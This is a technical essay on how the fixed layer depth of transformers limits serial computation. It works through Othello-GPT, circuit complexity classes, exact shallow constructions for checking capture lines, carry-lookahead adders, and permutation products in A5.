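# Fixed layer depth and the limits on serial rule execution in transformers

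## Othello's capture rule and a network with a fixed number of steps

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, turns each symbol of a sequence into a list of numbers and passes those lists through a stack of layers. The designer fixes the number of layers before training begins, so a hard input passes through as many layers as an easy one. Many procedures instead contain a loop that repeats a different number of times depending on the input.

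Researchers use the board game Othello to study how a transformer handles a task that is most naturally described as a loop. A short program can check every answer, and small transformers trained only on lists of moves almost always predict legal moves. Researchers disagree about how they do it. One view is that a network with few layers cannot implement anything like a rule, and that we should expect to find many overlapping rules of thumb inside it.

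### The rules of Othello

Othello is played on an eight-by-eight board, with columns A to H and rows 1 to 8, using discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Two black and two white discs start on the four centre squares, and Black moves first. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a player moves by placing a disc so that a row of one or more opposing discs has the player's colour at both ends, then flipping the discs in between. The US Othello Association's *Tournament Rules* add that the disc must go on a vacant square, that the row must be unbroken and may run vertically, horizontally or diagonally, and that a disc capturing in several directions at once flips all the captured rows.

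A move can capture in eight directions, counting both ways horizontally, vertically and along each diagonal, and it is legal if it captures in at least one of them. Players must move if they have a legal move and otherwise forfeit the turn. In the Federation's sample game, Black opens at C4, which traps the white disc on D4 against the black disc on E4 and turns D4 black. White can then play C3, E3 or C5.

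Flips do not cause further flips. If a capture leaves another disc between two of the opposite colour, that disc stays as it is, because a move captures only along lines that run through the newly placed disc. A player can therefore work out all of a move's flips from the board before the move, checking the directions in any order. Successive moves do depend on each other, since what move 31 captures depends on the colours left by move 30.

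### Checking a line with a loop

People check a line by walking along it, and so do ordinary programs. The Othello program in Invent with Python, a programming tutorial, has a short loop for one line inside a second loop over the eight directions. For a single direction, starting from an empty square, the check comes to this:

```
go one square from the new disc in the chosen direction
while this square is on the board and holds an opponent's disc:
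    go one square further
if the walk passed at least one opponent's disc
   and this square is on the board and holds the player's own disc:
    the move captures in this direction
```

A capture line, or ray, is the run of opponent's discs between the square being played and one of the player's own discs. On an eight-by-eight board it holds at most six discs, because the two ends take up two squares. The loop doesn't specify this limit, so it works on a board of any size. It stops as soon as it reaches an empty square, an edge or one of the player's own discs.

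Each round of the loop is a serial step, a computation that can't begin without the result of the previous one. The eight directions can be checked in parallel, and so can the different squares where a player might move. With 60 empty squares there are 480 walks, which could all be made at the same time. Depth is the number of steps that must happen one after another, and width is the amount of work done in parallel at each step.

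### What a transformer layer does

A layer is one transformer block: an attention step, which gathers information from other positions in the sequence, followed by an MLP step, a small network that works on each position separately. (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron.) Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2021), in *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*, write this out formally. Let $x_i^l$ be the list of numbers, or state, at position $i$ on its way into layer $l$, with layers numbered from 0. For one attention head, and with the restriction to earlier positions that GPT models add, the layer computes

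$$b_i^l = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j^l, \qquad x_i^{l+1} = f_l\left(x_i^l,\, b_i^l\right).$$

The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to one and depend on how well the states at $i$ and $j$ match. The function $f_l$ contains the MLP. A real layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own weights.

Everything on the right-hand side has the superscript $l$, so a state can draw only on the level directly below it, at its own position and at earlier ones. It cannot use higher states from earlier positions, even though these already exist when the model predicts move by move. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020) treats this restriction as a tradeoff for speed. A whole sequence can go through a layer at once because no position has to wait for another, but no position can build on the most processed summary of the past. The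 paper's Feedback Transformer gives each new position access to the top-level states of the earlier ones. Small, shallow versions of it did much better than comparable transformers on language modelling, translation and reinforcement learning, so the restriction measurably hurts performance, at least on those tasks.

In Othello, passing a computed board from one position to the next uses up one layer per move, and a game can last sixty moves. Suppose layer 5 finishes computing the board as it stands after move 20, so that the result is in the state $x_{20}^6$. At position 21, layers 0 to 5 cannot read this state, but layer 6 can. It can then apply move 21, which puts the updated board in $x_{21}^7$. Layer 7, the last layer, can apply one more move at position 22.

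A network with eight layers applies sixteen steps to every input, alternating between attention and MLP. One of these steps may do the work of several rounds of the loop, because a single attention step can collect information from all earlier moves and a single MLP unit can test a condition on many squares at once. Comparing six rounds with sixteen steps therefore doesn't show that the network has ten more steps than it needs. But the number of rounds in the loop can vary, while the number of steps in the network is fixed.

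### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, the network that most of this research examines. It has eight layers with eight attention heads each, and its states are lists of 512 numbers. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) gives its size as 25.3 million parameters and its longest input as 59 moves.

That input is a list of squares, not a picture of the board. The vocabulary has 60 entries, one for each square outside the four in the centre, and at the start of training nothing in it marks C4 as a neighbour of B4. The list also omits the colour of each disc. It has no symbol for a forfeited turn, so the network has to work out whose move it is from the position. The network can output only squares, so it has nowhere to write intermediate results.

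The main training set consists of 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, contrasts this with AlphaZero, a program that trains to win. Because the moves are random, a network can do no better than assign equal probability to every legal move. To do that, it must work out at every turn whether each square is a legal move.

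Li and colleagues found that Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. A version trained on a far smaller set of championship games had an error rate of 5.17%. To rule out memorisation, they removed every game that opened with C5 from the training data, a quarter of the game tree, and the error rate was still only 0.02%. C5 is a legal opening move in their setup because their starting position is a mirror image of the official one.

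However, the top guess is a lenient measure. Cao and colleagues summed the probability that the network gives to illegal moves and found that the total grows as the game goes on, reaching 7.1% at move 58, whereas the loop above has no such drift.

### Two jobs: rebuilding the board and finding the legal moves

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, offer a definition that separates what the network has to do. A game consists of a starting board $B_0$, an update rule $U$ that takes a move and a board to the next board, and a validation rule $V$ that takes a board to its set of legal moves. After moves $m_1, \dots, m_t$,

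$$B_t = U(m_t, B_{t-1}), \qquad \text{legal moves} = V(B_t).$$

Rebuilding the board means applying $U$ up to 59 times, each time to the previous result. Finding the legal moves means applying $V$ once. Both tasks involve walks along lines, but rebuilding the board requires sets of walks to be done in sequence, so a shortage of serial steps should impair it far more than finding the legal moves.

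The two rules can vary separately. Chawla and colleagues built a variant, NoMidFlip, that keeps Othello's validation rule but flips only the two outermost discs of a captured row. Eight-layer transformers with the same layout as Othello-GPT learned both games. They scored 0.995 on ordinary Othello and 0.988 on the variant, where 1 is ideal probabilities and 0 is a uniform guess over all moves.

The network may or may not divide the task this way. To test whether it represents the board internally, researchers use a linear probe, a linear classifier trained to read a fact, such as the colour of a square, from the model's activations. Li and colleagues first tried linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty", and the error never fell below 20%. A probe with one extra nonlinear stage reduced it to 1.7% after layer 6. The linear probes had done poorly because of the labels. As Chawla and colleagues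 recount, Nanda and colleagues showed that linear probes are enough when the classes are "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player to move.

A successful probe shows that a layer's activations contain the information and that a weighted sum can extract it. How the earlier layers produced the information remains open, because an accurate probe is equally consistent with a network that applies a rule and one that adds up many weak heuristics.

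### Compact rules and distributed heuristics

A compact rule, such as the loop, is a short description that gives the right answer for every square, direction and line length. A distributed heuristic is a set of many local tests, each often but not always right, whose sum gives the answer. One such test would be "If the square to the right holds an opponent's disc, raise the score of this square." It would fail whenever no friendly disc closes the line.

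If a network relies on heuristics, individual parts should give wrong results in cases that a researcher can name in advance, and other parts should outweigh them. The network's final errors should be concentrated in positions that are rare in the training data, and removing one part should do little damage because others overlap with it. A network with a compact rule should do as well on rare arrangements as on common ones. If it reuses one component for many squares, removing that component should cause errors on all of those squares at once.

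The number of parts in a network is poor evidence for or against a uniform rule. An MLP has no built-in means of applying one detector to every square, so a network that follows a uniform rule might still contain hundreds of separate detectors, one for each square and direction. They would look like an unorganized collection, even though a one-sentence rule could generate all of them. Complexity theory has a related notion of uniformity. Merrill and colleagues explain that a family of circuits is uniform if a single program with little memory can print out the circuit for any input size. Without that condition, the circuits for different sizes may have nothing in common.

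A parallel method can be exact. Strong Othello programs store the board as bitboards, strings of 64 bits with one bit per square. To generate moves, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Othello* page, they start from the player's own discs, spread across adjoining opposing discs in one direction, go one square further, and keep the squares that are empty. This handles every line in that direction at once and is always correct. A method that checked squares one at a time and stopped after three would be serial but heuristic.

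### Depth and width in circuits

Theorists study the trade between depth and width with circuits. A circuit is a network of logic gates without loops, leading from input bits to an output bit. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output, which Merrill and colleagues liken to running time on an idealised, fully parallel computer. Width is then the number of gates that work side by side at one level. A circuit accepts inputs of one length only, so the theory deals in families, with one circuit for each length $n$, and asks how they grow. Three classes matter here, all with a number of gates that grows no faster than a polynomial in $n$:

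- AC0 has constant depth and uses AND and OR gates with any number of inputs.
- TC0 also has constant depth, and adds gates that test whether at least $k$ of their inputs are 1. A majority gate is the familiar example.
- NC1 allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of $n$, but each gate takes only two inputs.

Merrill and colleagues place an idealised transformer within TC0. The problem of deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s is in TC0 but not in AC0. TC0 lies inside NC1, and nobody has proved that NC1 is larger.

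None of this settles anything about a single board, because an eight-by-eight board does not grow. Merrill and colleagues use a lemma stating that a circuit of depth 3 can compute any yes-or-no function of $c$ bits with at most $2^c + c + 1$ gates. At two bits per square, a whole board takes 128 bits, so a circuit of depth 3 could decide whether a given move is legal if it had about $10^{38}$ gates. On a board of fixed size, then, too little depth never makes the task impossible in principle, but the circuit may have to be absurdly wide, depending on how much structure the task has.

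### The argument from few layers to heuristics

The case for expecting heuristics in Othello-GPT goes as follows.

1. The network has few layers: eight, or sixteen steps in turn.
2. It therefore cannot iterate step by step for as long as a line or a game may require.
3. It must therefore do its work in parallel, with many tests side by side.
4. What it learns will therefore be a collection of redundant heuristics.

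The network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do in sequence. This is a strong reason to doubt that it replays a 59-move game one move at a time, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it checks a line of six discs one by one, since sixteen steps might well be enough for that. The limit does imply that the network does some work in parallel, though some still happens in sequence.

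The step from limited depth to heuristics is the doubtful part of the argument, because bitboard programs are both parallel and exact. The argument also needs to establish either that no exact parallel method fits in a network of this size, or that one fits but training fails to find it. Redundancy is even harder to explain by a lack of layers, since an exact parallel method needs only one test per case, and a network that covers the same case several times must have spare width.

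A depth ablation can partly test the argument. Researchers train models with different numbers of layers, or bypass layers in a trained model, and measure what is lost. If the shortage of layers produces the heuristics, models with more layers should rely on them less.

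## Checking one capture line on a known board

Suppose that at some layer, the network's state at the current position contains all 64 squares of the board, each labelled "mine", "theirs" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move. (Othello-GPT first has to rebuild this board from the list of moves, which is a separate and harder job.) The network still has to apply the validation rule. The smallest part of that rule is checking whether a disc placed on one empty square would capture anything in one direction.

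A network could answer by copying the loop. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, describe the general method, in which a transformer with $T$ layers can run a process of $T$ steps by carrying out one step in each layer. The longest line from a square to the edge of the board has seven squares, so the walk would take about seven layers. Eight layers are enough if the board is available from the start. If the board is complete only after layer 4, layers 5 to 7 can examine just three squares, and the network misses every capture of three or more discs.

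Liu and colleagues call a network a "shortcut" if it exactly reproduces the results of the step-by-step process with far fewer layers than steps. A shortcut for a single capture line is easy to write down.

### The walk as one formula

Call the squares in the chosen direction $q_1, q_2, \dots, q_L$, counting outward from the square being played to the edge of the board. Let $T_i$ mean that $q_i$ holds one of their discs and $M_i$ that it holds one of mine. With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the move captures in this direction exactly when the following is true:

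$$\bigvee_{k=1}^{L-1} \left(T_1 \wedge T_2 \wedge \dots \wedge T_k \wedge M_{k+1}\right)$$

The number $k$ is the number of discs captured. For a line of four squares, the formula is

$$(T_1 \wedge M_2) \vee (T_1 \wedge T_2 \wedge M_3) \vee (T_1 \wedge T_2 \wedge T_3 \wedge M_4).$$

No bracket depends on the result of another, so a network can evaluate all of them at once and then take the OR. This takes two levels of gates, however long the line is. The brackets also encode the loop's stopping conditions. For example, if $q_3$ is empty, $T_3$ and $M_3$ are both false, so every bracket that reaches $q_3$ is false.

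The other seven directions add no depth either. A move is legal if it captures in at least one direction, so the brackets for all eight directions can go into the same OR. The square being played must also be empty, which adds one condition to each bracket.

Two levels are enough only if a gate can take many inputs. Angluin's lecture notes for Computer Science 201a show that with two-input gates, an AND of $n$ inputs takes a minimum of $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ levels. A seven-input AND then takes three levels and a six-input OR takes three more, which is little better than checking six discs one at a time. An MLP unit doesn't have this restriction. It computes a weighted sum over all 512 numbers in the state, so an AND of seven conditions takes a single step, just as an AND of two does.

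A unit can compute such an AND by giving each of the $m$ conditions a weight of 1, subtracting $m-1$ from the total, and outputting the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. With seven conditions, the output is $7-6=1$ if they all hold and 0 if any fails. The unit then adds its output to the score of the square being played.

Within one direction, at most one bracket can be true, because $q_{k+1}$ has to be the first square that isn't theirs, so adding up the outputs gives the same result as an OR. But a move can capture in several directions at once, and one that captures in three scores 3 while one that captures in a single direction scores 1. Othello-GPT's training rewards equal probabilities for all legal moves, so a later step has to make these scores equal. Two more units per square can do this by computing $r(s) - r(s-1)$, where $s$ is the score and $r(z)$ is the larger of $z$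 and 0. The difference is 0 when $s$ is 0 and 1 when $s$ is any larger whole number. The complete check therefore makes no mistakes and uses two of the network's eight MLP steps.

### How many board patterns there are

Each bracket describes one board pattern, an exact arrangement of discs on one line that makes a move on one square legal. The network needs one AND for each pattern.

A move in the first column of a row has seven squares to its right, so it can capture between one and six discs in that direction, which gives six patterns. A move in the second column has five patterns, and so on down to one in the sixth column and none in the last two. That makes $6+5+4+3+2+1=21$ patterns to the right and another 21 to the left, or 42 per row. Columns work the same way, so the eight rows and eight columns give $16 \times 42 = 672$ patterns.

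By the same argument, a line of $n$ squares has $(n-1)(n-2)$ patterns. In each diagonal direction, the board has one line of eight squares and two each of seven, six, five, four and three, plus some that are too short for a capture. Each direction therefore has $42 + 2(30+20+12+6+2) = 182$ patterns, which makes 364 for all the diagonals and 1,036 for the whole board.

| Discs captured | Rows and columns | Diagonals | Together |
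|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 192 | 144 | 336 |
| 2 | 160 | 100 | 260 |
| 3 | 128 | 64 | 192 |
| 4 | 96 | 36 | 132 |
| 5 | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| 6 | 32 | 4 | 36 |
| All | 672 | 364 | 1,036 |

Some of these patterns never matter, because discs occupy the four centre squares from the start, so nobody plays there. D4 has five patterns along its row, five along its column, five on one diagonal and four on the other, which makes 19. The other three centre squares also have 19 each, so removing the patterns for all four leaves $1{,}036 - 76 = 960$.

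The 960 patterns are spread fairly evenly over the 60 squares that players can use. A corner has 18, the other edge squares have 16, the squares one step in from the edge have 15, and those in the next ring have 17. A corner has the most even though only three lines leave it, because each one runs the full length of the board.

Each MLP step in Othello-GPT has 2,048 units, four times the length of the state. One unit for every pattern would take up 47% of a single MLP step. A checker with no errors and no redundancy would fit easily, at least as far as the number of units goes. (Which neurons the trained model actually has is an empirical matter.)

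These figures are small only because the rule has structure. Seven squares with three possible contents each have $3^7 = 2{,}187$ arrangements, so a lookup table for one direction from one corner would need more units than a whole MLP step has. Six ANDs can replace that table because each can ignore every square beyond the disc that closes the line.

Larger boards need more width but no more depth. On a board with sides of $n$ squares, the number of patterns is

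$$\frac{(n-1)(n-2)(10n-6)}{3},$$

which grows roughly as the cube of $n$. A ten-by-ten board has 2,256 patterns, or 2,148 without the centre squares, so one unit per pattern would no longer quite fit into 2,048 units. A network of this size would have to spread the patterns over two MLP steps, or find a more economical method.

### A whole scan in one unit

A more compact method uses a single threshold unit to check an entire line of any length up to seven. The unit computes a weighted sum and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a cutoff and 0 otherwise.

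Each square on the line scores 0 if it holds an opponent's disc, +1 if it holds one of mine, and −1 if it is empty. The adjacent square $q_1$ also scores −1 if it holds one of my discs, because then there is nothing to capture. The weights halve at each square, from $1/2$ for $q_1$ and $1/4$ for $q_2$ down to $1/128$ for $q_7$. The move captures in this direction exactly when the weighted sum of the scores is positive.

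Suppose a player is considering A1 and looks along the first row. The table shows two possible lines, with weights and contributions in 128ths.

| | B1 | C1 | D1 | E1 | F1 | G1 | H1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | |
| First line | theirs | theirs | mine | empty | empty | empty | empty | |
| Contribution | 0 | 0 | +16 | −8 | −4 | −2 | −1 | +1 |
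| Second line | theirs | theirs | empty | mine | mine | mine | mine | |
| Contribution | 0 | 0 | −16 | +8 | +4 | +2 | +1 | −1 |

On the first line, the disc on D1 closes the run, so the move captures B1 and C1. That disc adds 16/128 to the sum, and the four empty squares behind it subtract only 15/128. On the second line, the gap at D1 breaks the run, and the four friendly discs behind it add too little to offset the gap.

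The reason this always works is that each weight is larger than all the later weights combined. Their discs contribute nothing, so the first square that isn't theirs makes the first contribution. If that square is $q_j$, it contributes $2^{-j}$ with a plus or minus sign, while the squares behind it can contribute at most

$$2^{-(j+1)} + \dots + 2^{-L} = 2^{-j} - 2^{-L}.$$

They can therefore never change the sign. If their discs run to the edge, the sum is 0 and the move captures nothing. A cutoff of 1/256 separates that case from the smallest possible positive sum, 1/128.

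A network would need one such unit for every square and direction with at least two squares ahead. There are 336 of these lines, the same as the number of one-disc patterns, since each line has exactly one such pattern. Excluding the centre squares leaves 304. An ordinary MLP unit has no built-in cutoff, but a pair of them can produce the same effect. If $N$ is the sum in 128ths, then $r(N) - r(N-1)$ is 1 for a capture and 0 otherwise. Two units for each of the 304 lines makes 608, compared with 960 for one unit per pattern.

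The construction is an instance of a general result about decision lists, which Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, introduced as a way to represent concepts that a program could learn from examples. A decision list is a series of tests, each with an answer attached. The first test that holds determines the answer, and the last one always holds, so there is always an answer. For a capture line, the list begins like this:

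1. If $q_1$ is mine or empty, no.
2. If $q_2$ is mine, yes.
3. If $q_2$ is empty, no.
4. If $q_3$ is mine, yes.

The list continues this way to the edge and ends with "otherwise, no". Splitting its first line into two gives a 1-decision list, in which each test checks one yes-or-no fact. In the formula with ANDs and ORs, by contrast, the pattern for six captured discs has to check all seven squares, because changing any one of them can spoil the capture. The list doesn't need those long ANDs because its tests are applied in order.

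Every 1-decision list is a linear threshold function, so one weighted sum with a cutoff can compute it. Servedio, Tan and Thaler (2012) give a more general construction that contains a proof in *Attribute-Efficient Learning and Weight-Degree Tradeoffs for Polynomial Threshold Functions*. They divide a list into blocks and give each block three times the weight of the next. With one test per block, the first test that holds outweighs all the later ones. The Othello unit is derived here from the same idea, not from a published analysis of the game. One weight per square, halving from each square to the next, is enough because "mine" and "empty" can't both be true of the same square.

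### The carry in binary addition

Computer engineers faced the same problem long ago in binary addition. At school we learn to add from right to left, and the carry into each column depends on the carry into the column before. A ripple-carry adder does this in hardware, so it can't finish the last column until it has finished all the others.

Each column corresponds to a type of Othello square, depending on its digits. A column with two 1s generates a carry whatever arrives from the right, and corresponds to "mine". A column with exactly one 1 passes on whatever arrives, and corresponds to "theirs". A column with two 0s stops any incoming carry, and corresponds to "empty". A given column receives a carry exactly when the nearest column to its right that doesn't simply pass the carry on generates one. The only difference is that Othello also requires at least one of the opponent's discs in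 between.

In $0111 + 0001$, the rightmost column has two 1s and generates a carry. The next two columns each have a single 1 and pass the carry on, so the fourth column receives it. From left to right, the three columns after the fourth correspond to the capture line "theirs, theirs, mine".

Viola and Nethaji (2009), in *Arithmetic in Log-Depth Circuits*, note that the computation of the carries "appears sequential" and then write each one as a single formula. With $X_j$ and $Y_j$ for the digits of the two numbers in column $j$, the carry into column $i$ is

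$$c_i = \bigvee_{j<i} \left( X_j \wedge Y_j \wedge \bigwedge_{k=j+1}^{i-1} (X_k \vee Y_k) \right).$$

A carry reaches a column if some earlier column generated it and every column in between passed it on. Computing carries this way is called carry-lookahead. Apart from the small ORs on the digits, it is the same OR of ANDs as the legality formula. Its depth is constant if gates can take any number of inputs, and grows with the logarithm of the number of digits if they take only two. The outline *Addition Limits* writes out the first few carries in this form. The carry out of the third column is 1 in any of four cases: the third column generates it, the second generates it and the third passes it on, the first generates it and both later columns pass it on, or a carry enters from outside and all three columns pass it on. Each further carry has one more case, as each further square on an Othello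 line adds one more pattern.

Even the single-unit method has a counterpart, and it makes the halving weights look much less like a trick. The carry out of the first $m$ columns, numbered from 0 on the right, is 1 exactly when the two numbers formed by those columns add up to at least $2^m$. Since $1 + 2 + \dots + 2^{m-1} = 2^m - 1$, that is the same as

$$\sum_{j=0}^{m-1} 2^j (X_j + Y_j - 1) > 0.$$

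The expression in brackets is +1 for a column that generates a carry, 0 for one that passes a carry on and −1 for one that stops it. These are the scores for "mine", "theirs" and "empty", respectively, and the weights are binary place values.

Another method falls between the walk and the two-level formula. In *Parallel Prefix Computation*, Ladner and Fischer (1980) treat a sequential adder as a finite-state machine and turn it into a circuit. For $n$-digit numbers, the circuit has depth $2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 2$ and at most $14n$ gates. The method combines neighbouring stretches in pairs. For an Othello line, each stretch can be summarised as "all theirs", "the first other square is mine" or "the first other square is empty". Two joined stretches take the summary of the nearer one, unless it is "all theirs", in which case they take that of the farther one. Three rounds are enough for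 seven squares, and a final check that $q_1$ is theirs completes the test.

Liu and colleagues prove related results for transformers, and adders are among the tasks they cover. They show that a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine exactly with depth that grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, and that constant depth is enough for a large class of machines. The machine that checks an Othello line is one of the easiest in that class because it never returns to a stage it has left. It starts, passes over the opponent's discs, and ends in success or failure.

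A carry-lookahead adder gives the same sum as a ripple-carry adder for every pair of numbers, but it checks many overlapping local conditions instead of passing a carry from column to column.

### The price in width and precision

Shorter circuits involve tradeoffs. The online notes *Carry Lookahead Adders* describe a compromise for 32-digit numbers that uses lookahead inside small groups and ordinary rippling between them. Eight groups of four digits reduce the chain of waiting from 32 steps to 8. Four groups of eight are faster still, but the circuit is larger and uses more power. On an Othello board, avoiding the walk takes 960 units, one per pattern. The halving weights reduce this to 304 threshold units but leave a much smaller margin for error.

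A unit that tests for one pattern has a wide margin for error. If it adds up seven conditions, the total is 7 when they all hold and at most 6 otherwise, so the cutoff can be 6.5. The result is still correct if every condition is off by up to about 7%. For the unit that scans a whole line of seven squares, the closest cases are only 1/256 from the cutoff, so an error of 0.4% in every score, all in the wrong direction, can flip the result. The scan therefore needs a very accurate copy of the board, while the pattern units can use a fairly rough one. Storing the number 1/128 is easy for a computer and isn't the difficulty.

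Choosing better weights can't avoid this. A disc of mine that closes a run must outweigh any number of empty squares behind it, and an empty square that breaks a run must outweigh any number of my discs behind it, so the weights must grow steeply towards the square being played. Servedio and colleagues discuss the standard hard case, a decision list called ODD-MAX-BIT, whose answer depends on whether the last 1 in a string is in an odd position. Othello lines contain this problem. If $q_1$ is theirs, and the squares after it alternate between ones that can only be theirs or mine and ones that can only be theirs or empty, then whether the move captures depends only on whether the first square that isn't theirs is in an odd or an even position.

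Richard Beigel showed that if a weighted sum of ANDs with up to $d$ inputs each solves ODD-MAX-BIT on $k$ bits, its weights, written as whole numbers, must add up to at least $2^{\Omega(k/d^2)}$, where $\Omega$ hides a constant factor in the exponent. With $d=1$, the sum contains only single facts, as in the one-unit scan, and the total weight has to grow exponentially with the length of the line. Longer ANDs reduce the total weight needed. The two Othello constructions are the ends of this range. One uses ANDs of up to seven squares with equal weights, and the other uses single squares with steeply varying weights.

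A network with a spare layer can also use it in place of steep, high-precision weights. *Alternation Depth of Threshold Decision Lists* (Podolskii and Prior, 2025) summarises the known results on threshold units. Units whose weights grow only polynomially with the number of inputs are strictly weaker than units with unlimited weights, but two layers of the restricted units can compute everything that a single unrestricted unit can, and more.

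A network with too little precision ends up with something close to a heuristic. Suppose that each weight in the scan is 0.6 times the one before it instead of half. Two squares that oppose the deciding one from behind it then add up to at most $0.6 + 0.36 = 0.96$ of its weight, so the sign is still right. If the three squares directly behind it all oppose it, they add up to about 1.18, and the sign is wrong. This unit can fail only on lines where at least three squares behind the deciding one oppose it.

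On a known board, a network with a fixed number of layers can't check a line by walking along it at one layer per square if the line has more squares than there are layers left. The network doesn't have to approximate, though, because the exact method with one unit per pattern takes only two MLP steps, with 960 units in the first and 120 in the second, and tolerates a moderately noisy board. If a trained eight-layer model still checks lines by rules of thumb, line length can't be the reason. Training may fail to find the exact method, or rebuilding the board may leave too few layers or too inaccurate a board for it.

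## Products of permutations and repeated local rules, where depth is the measured limit

A few layers can check a capture line exactly because the result depends only on the nearest square that isn't the opponent's. In other step-by-step tasks, the result depends on every step and on the order of the steps. The standard example is multiplying a long list of permutations. Under a widely held conjecture, no fixed number of layers is enough for lists of every length. Trained transformers fail on this task at a length that depends on how many layers they have.

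### Multiplying permutations of five objects

A permutation rearranges objects in a row. Suppose permutation $a$ moves the third object to the front, turning ABCDE into CABDE, and permutation $b$ moves the last object into third place, turning ABCDE into ABECD. The product of a list of permutations is the single rearrangement that results from doing them one after another. Doing $a$ and then $b$ gives CAEBD, while doing $b$ and then $a$ gives EABCD, so the order matters.

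Five objects have 120 permutations, which form a group called $S_5$. Most experiments use only the 60 that an even number of swaps can produce. These form a group called $A_5$, and both $a$ and $b$ belong to it. The network reads a list of $n$ of these permutations, each written as one symbol, and has to output their product. A random guess is right once in 60 tries. A simple loop can compute the product by storing the current arrangement and applying the $n$ permutations to it one at a time.

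Every permutation can be undone, so changing any single entry in the list changes the product. The network therefore has to use every entry, whereas on a capture line it can ignore some. This alone doesn't make the task hard. Adding numbers modulo 60 also depends on every entry, but a network can do it by counting how often each number occurs and computing the total from those counts.

A task can depend on the order of its instructions and still need only a fixed number of rounds of counting. Suppose a walker on a circular track receives a list of instructions, each either "step" or "turn round". Swapping two instructions can change where the walker ends up, but a network can find the final position in two rounds, however long the list is. In the first round, it counts the turns before each step, which tells it whether that step goes forwards or backwards. In the second, it subtracts the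 backward steps from the forward ones. Mathematicians call a machine solvable if it breaks up in this way into a fixed number of counters and simple memory units, and $A_5$ is the smallest group that is not solvable.

### The TC0 bound and its conditions

One pass through a transformer is a TC0 computation if the number of layers does not change as the input length $n$ grows, the context grows no faster than a polynomial in $n$, and the network stores each number with about $\log n$ bits. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) takes these conditions from a 2023 proof by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal. A precision of about $\log n$ bits is enough to average over all positions, and therefore to count. With a constant number of bits, the bound tightens to AC0.

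*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that a transformer of fixed depth stays within TC0 even if its width grows polynomially with $n$, provided that a program with little memory can compute the weights. Running the network a fixed number of times doesn't get past this limit either. Writing out intermediate results helps if their number grows with the input, because each written symbol goes through all the layers again.

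The permutation task lies in NC1, and David Barrington proved that every problem in NC1 reduces to it. The task is therefore outside TC0 if and only if TC0 and NC1 are different classes, which is still unproven. As with a single Othello board, the bound does not apply to lists of any single fixed length.

He and colleagues show that even a heuristic that is usually right is impossible here, assuming a slightly stronger version of the conjecture, that constant-depth circuits fail at every sufficiently large length and not merely at infinitely many. Under that assumption, a circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size scores at most $1/60 + n^{-k}$ on random lists, for any constant $k$ and large enough $n$, which is almost no better than guessing.

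Their proof uses a disguise. Take any list $g_1, \dots, g_n$ with product $y$, choose random permutations $h_0, \dots, h_n$, and replace each entry by

$$\tilde g_i = h_{i-1}^{-1}\, g_i\, h_i.$$

The new list is completely random, but neighbouring $h$'s cancel in its product, leaving $h_0^{-1}\, y\, h_n$, so anyone who knows the $h$'s can recover $y$. If a shallow circuit did even slightly better than guessing on random lists, many copies of it could run in parallel on different randomized versions of one hard list, and comparing their answers would reveal $y$. This would give an exact shallow solution for every list, which the conjecture rules out.

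This matters for the argument that few layers lead to heuristics. In the case where theory gives the strongest reason to think depth is too small, a network without enough layers doesn't use rules of thumb that work most of the time, because none exist for long lists.

### Combining neighbouring updates in pairs

However, a network doesn't need one layer per permutation. Because $(g_1 g_2)(g_3 g_4)$ equals $((g_1 g_2) g_3) g_4$, it can combine neighbouring pairs of updates at the same time, as in the three-round check of a capture line. Liu and colleagues use this method to reach logarithmic depth for any finite automaton.

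This example uses the eight-step list $a, b, b, a, a, b, a, a$. Each entry below shows what a stretch of the list does to ABCDE.

| | Steps 1–2 | Steps 3–4 | Steps 5–6 | Steps 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | $a$, $b$ | $b$, $a$ | $a$, $b$ | $a$, $a$ |
| Round 1 | CAEBD | EABCD | CAEBD | BCADE |
| Round 2 | DCAEB (steps 1–4) | | AECBD (steps 5–8) | |
| Round 3 | DBACE (steps 1–8) | | | |

In the last round, AECBD means "take the objects in places 1, 5, 3, 2 and 4". Applying this to DCAEB gives DBACE, the same result as carrying out the eight steps one by one. Both methods use seven multiplications, but the loop does them one after another, while the table does them in three rounds of four, two and one. A list of 1,024 steps needs ten rounds.

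In a transformer, one attention step can fetch the neighbouring product and one MLP step can multiply it by the current one. To compute the running product at every position, each position looks back one place, then two, then four, so the number of positions its product covers doubles each time.

The network has to carry whole updates instead of a single state. A loop stores only the current state, but a combined update has to specify where each possible starting state would end up. For an automaton with $|Q|$ states, the construction by Liu and colleagues needs hidden states of a size proportional to $|Q|$ and an MLP width proportional to $|Q|^2$. Neither grows with the length of the list. Saving layers without exploiting structure would take far more space. If each of ten layers looked up a combination of ten permutations from $A_5$ in a single table, each table would need about $60^{10}$,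 or $6 \times 10^{17}$, entries.

Solvable automata need only constant depth, but the general construction has a depth of order $|Q|^2 \log |Q|$ and a width that grows at least exponentially with the number of states $|Q|$. Part of the MLP width also grows in proportion to the number of steps, because an ordinary MLP has to store the remainder for every count that can occur.

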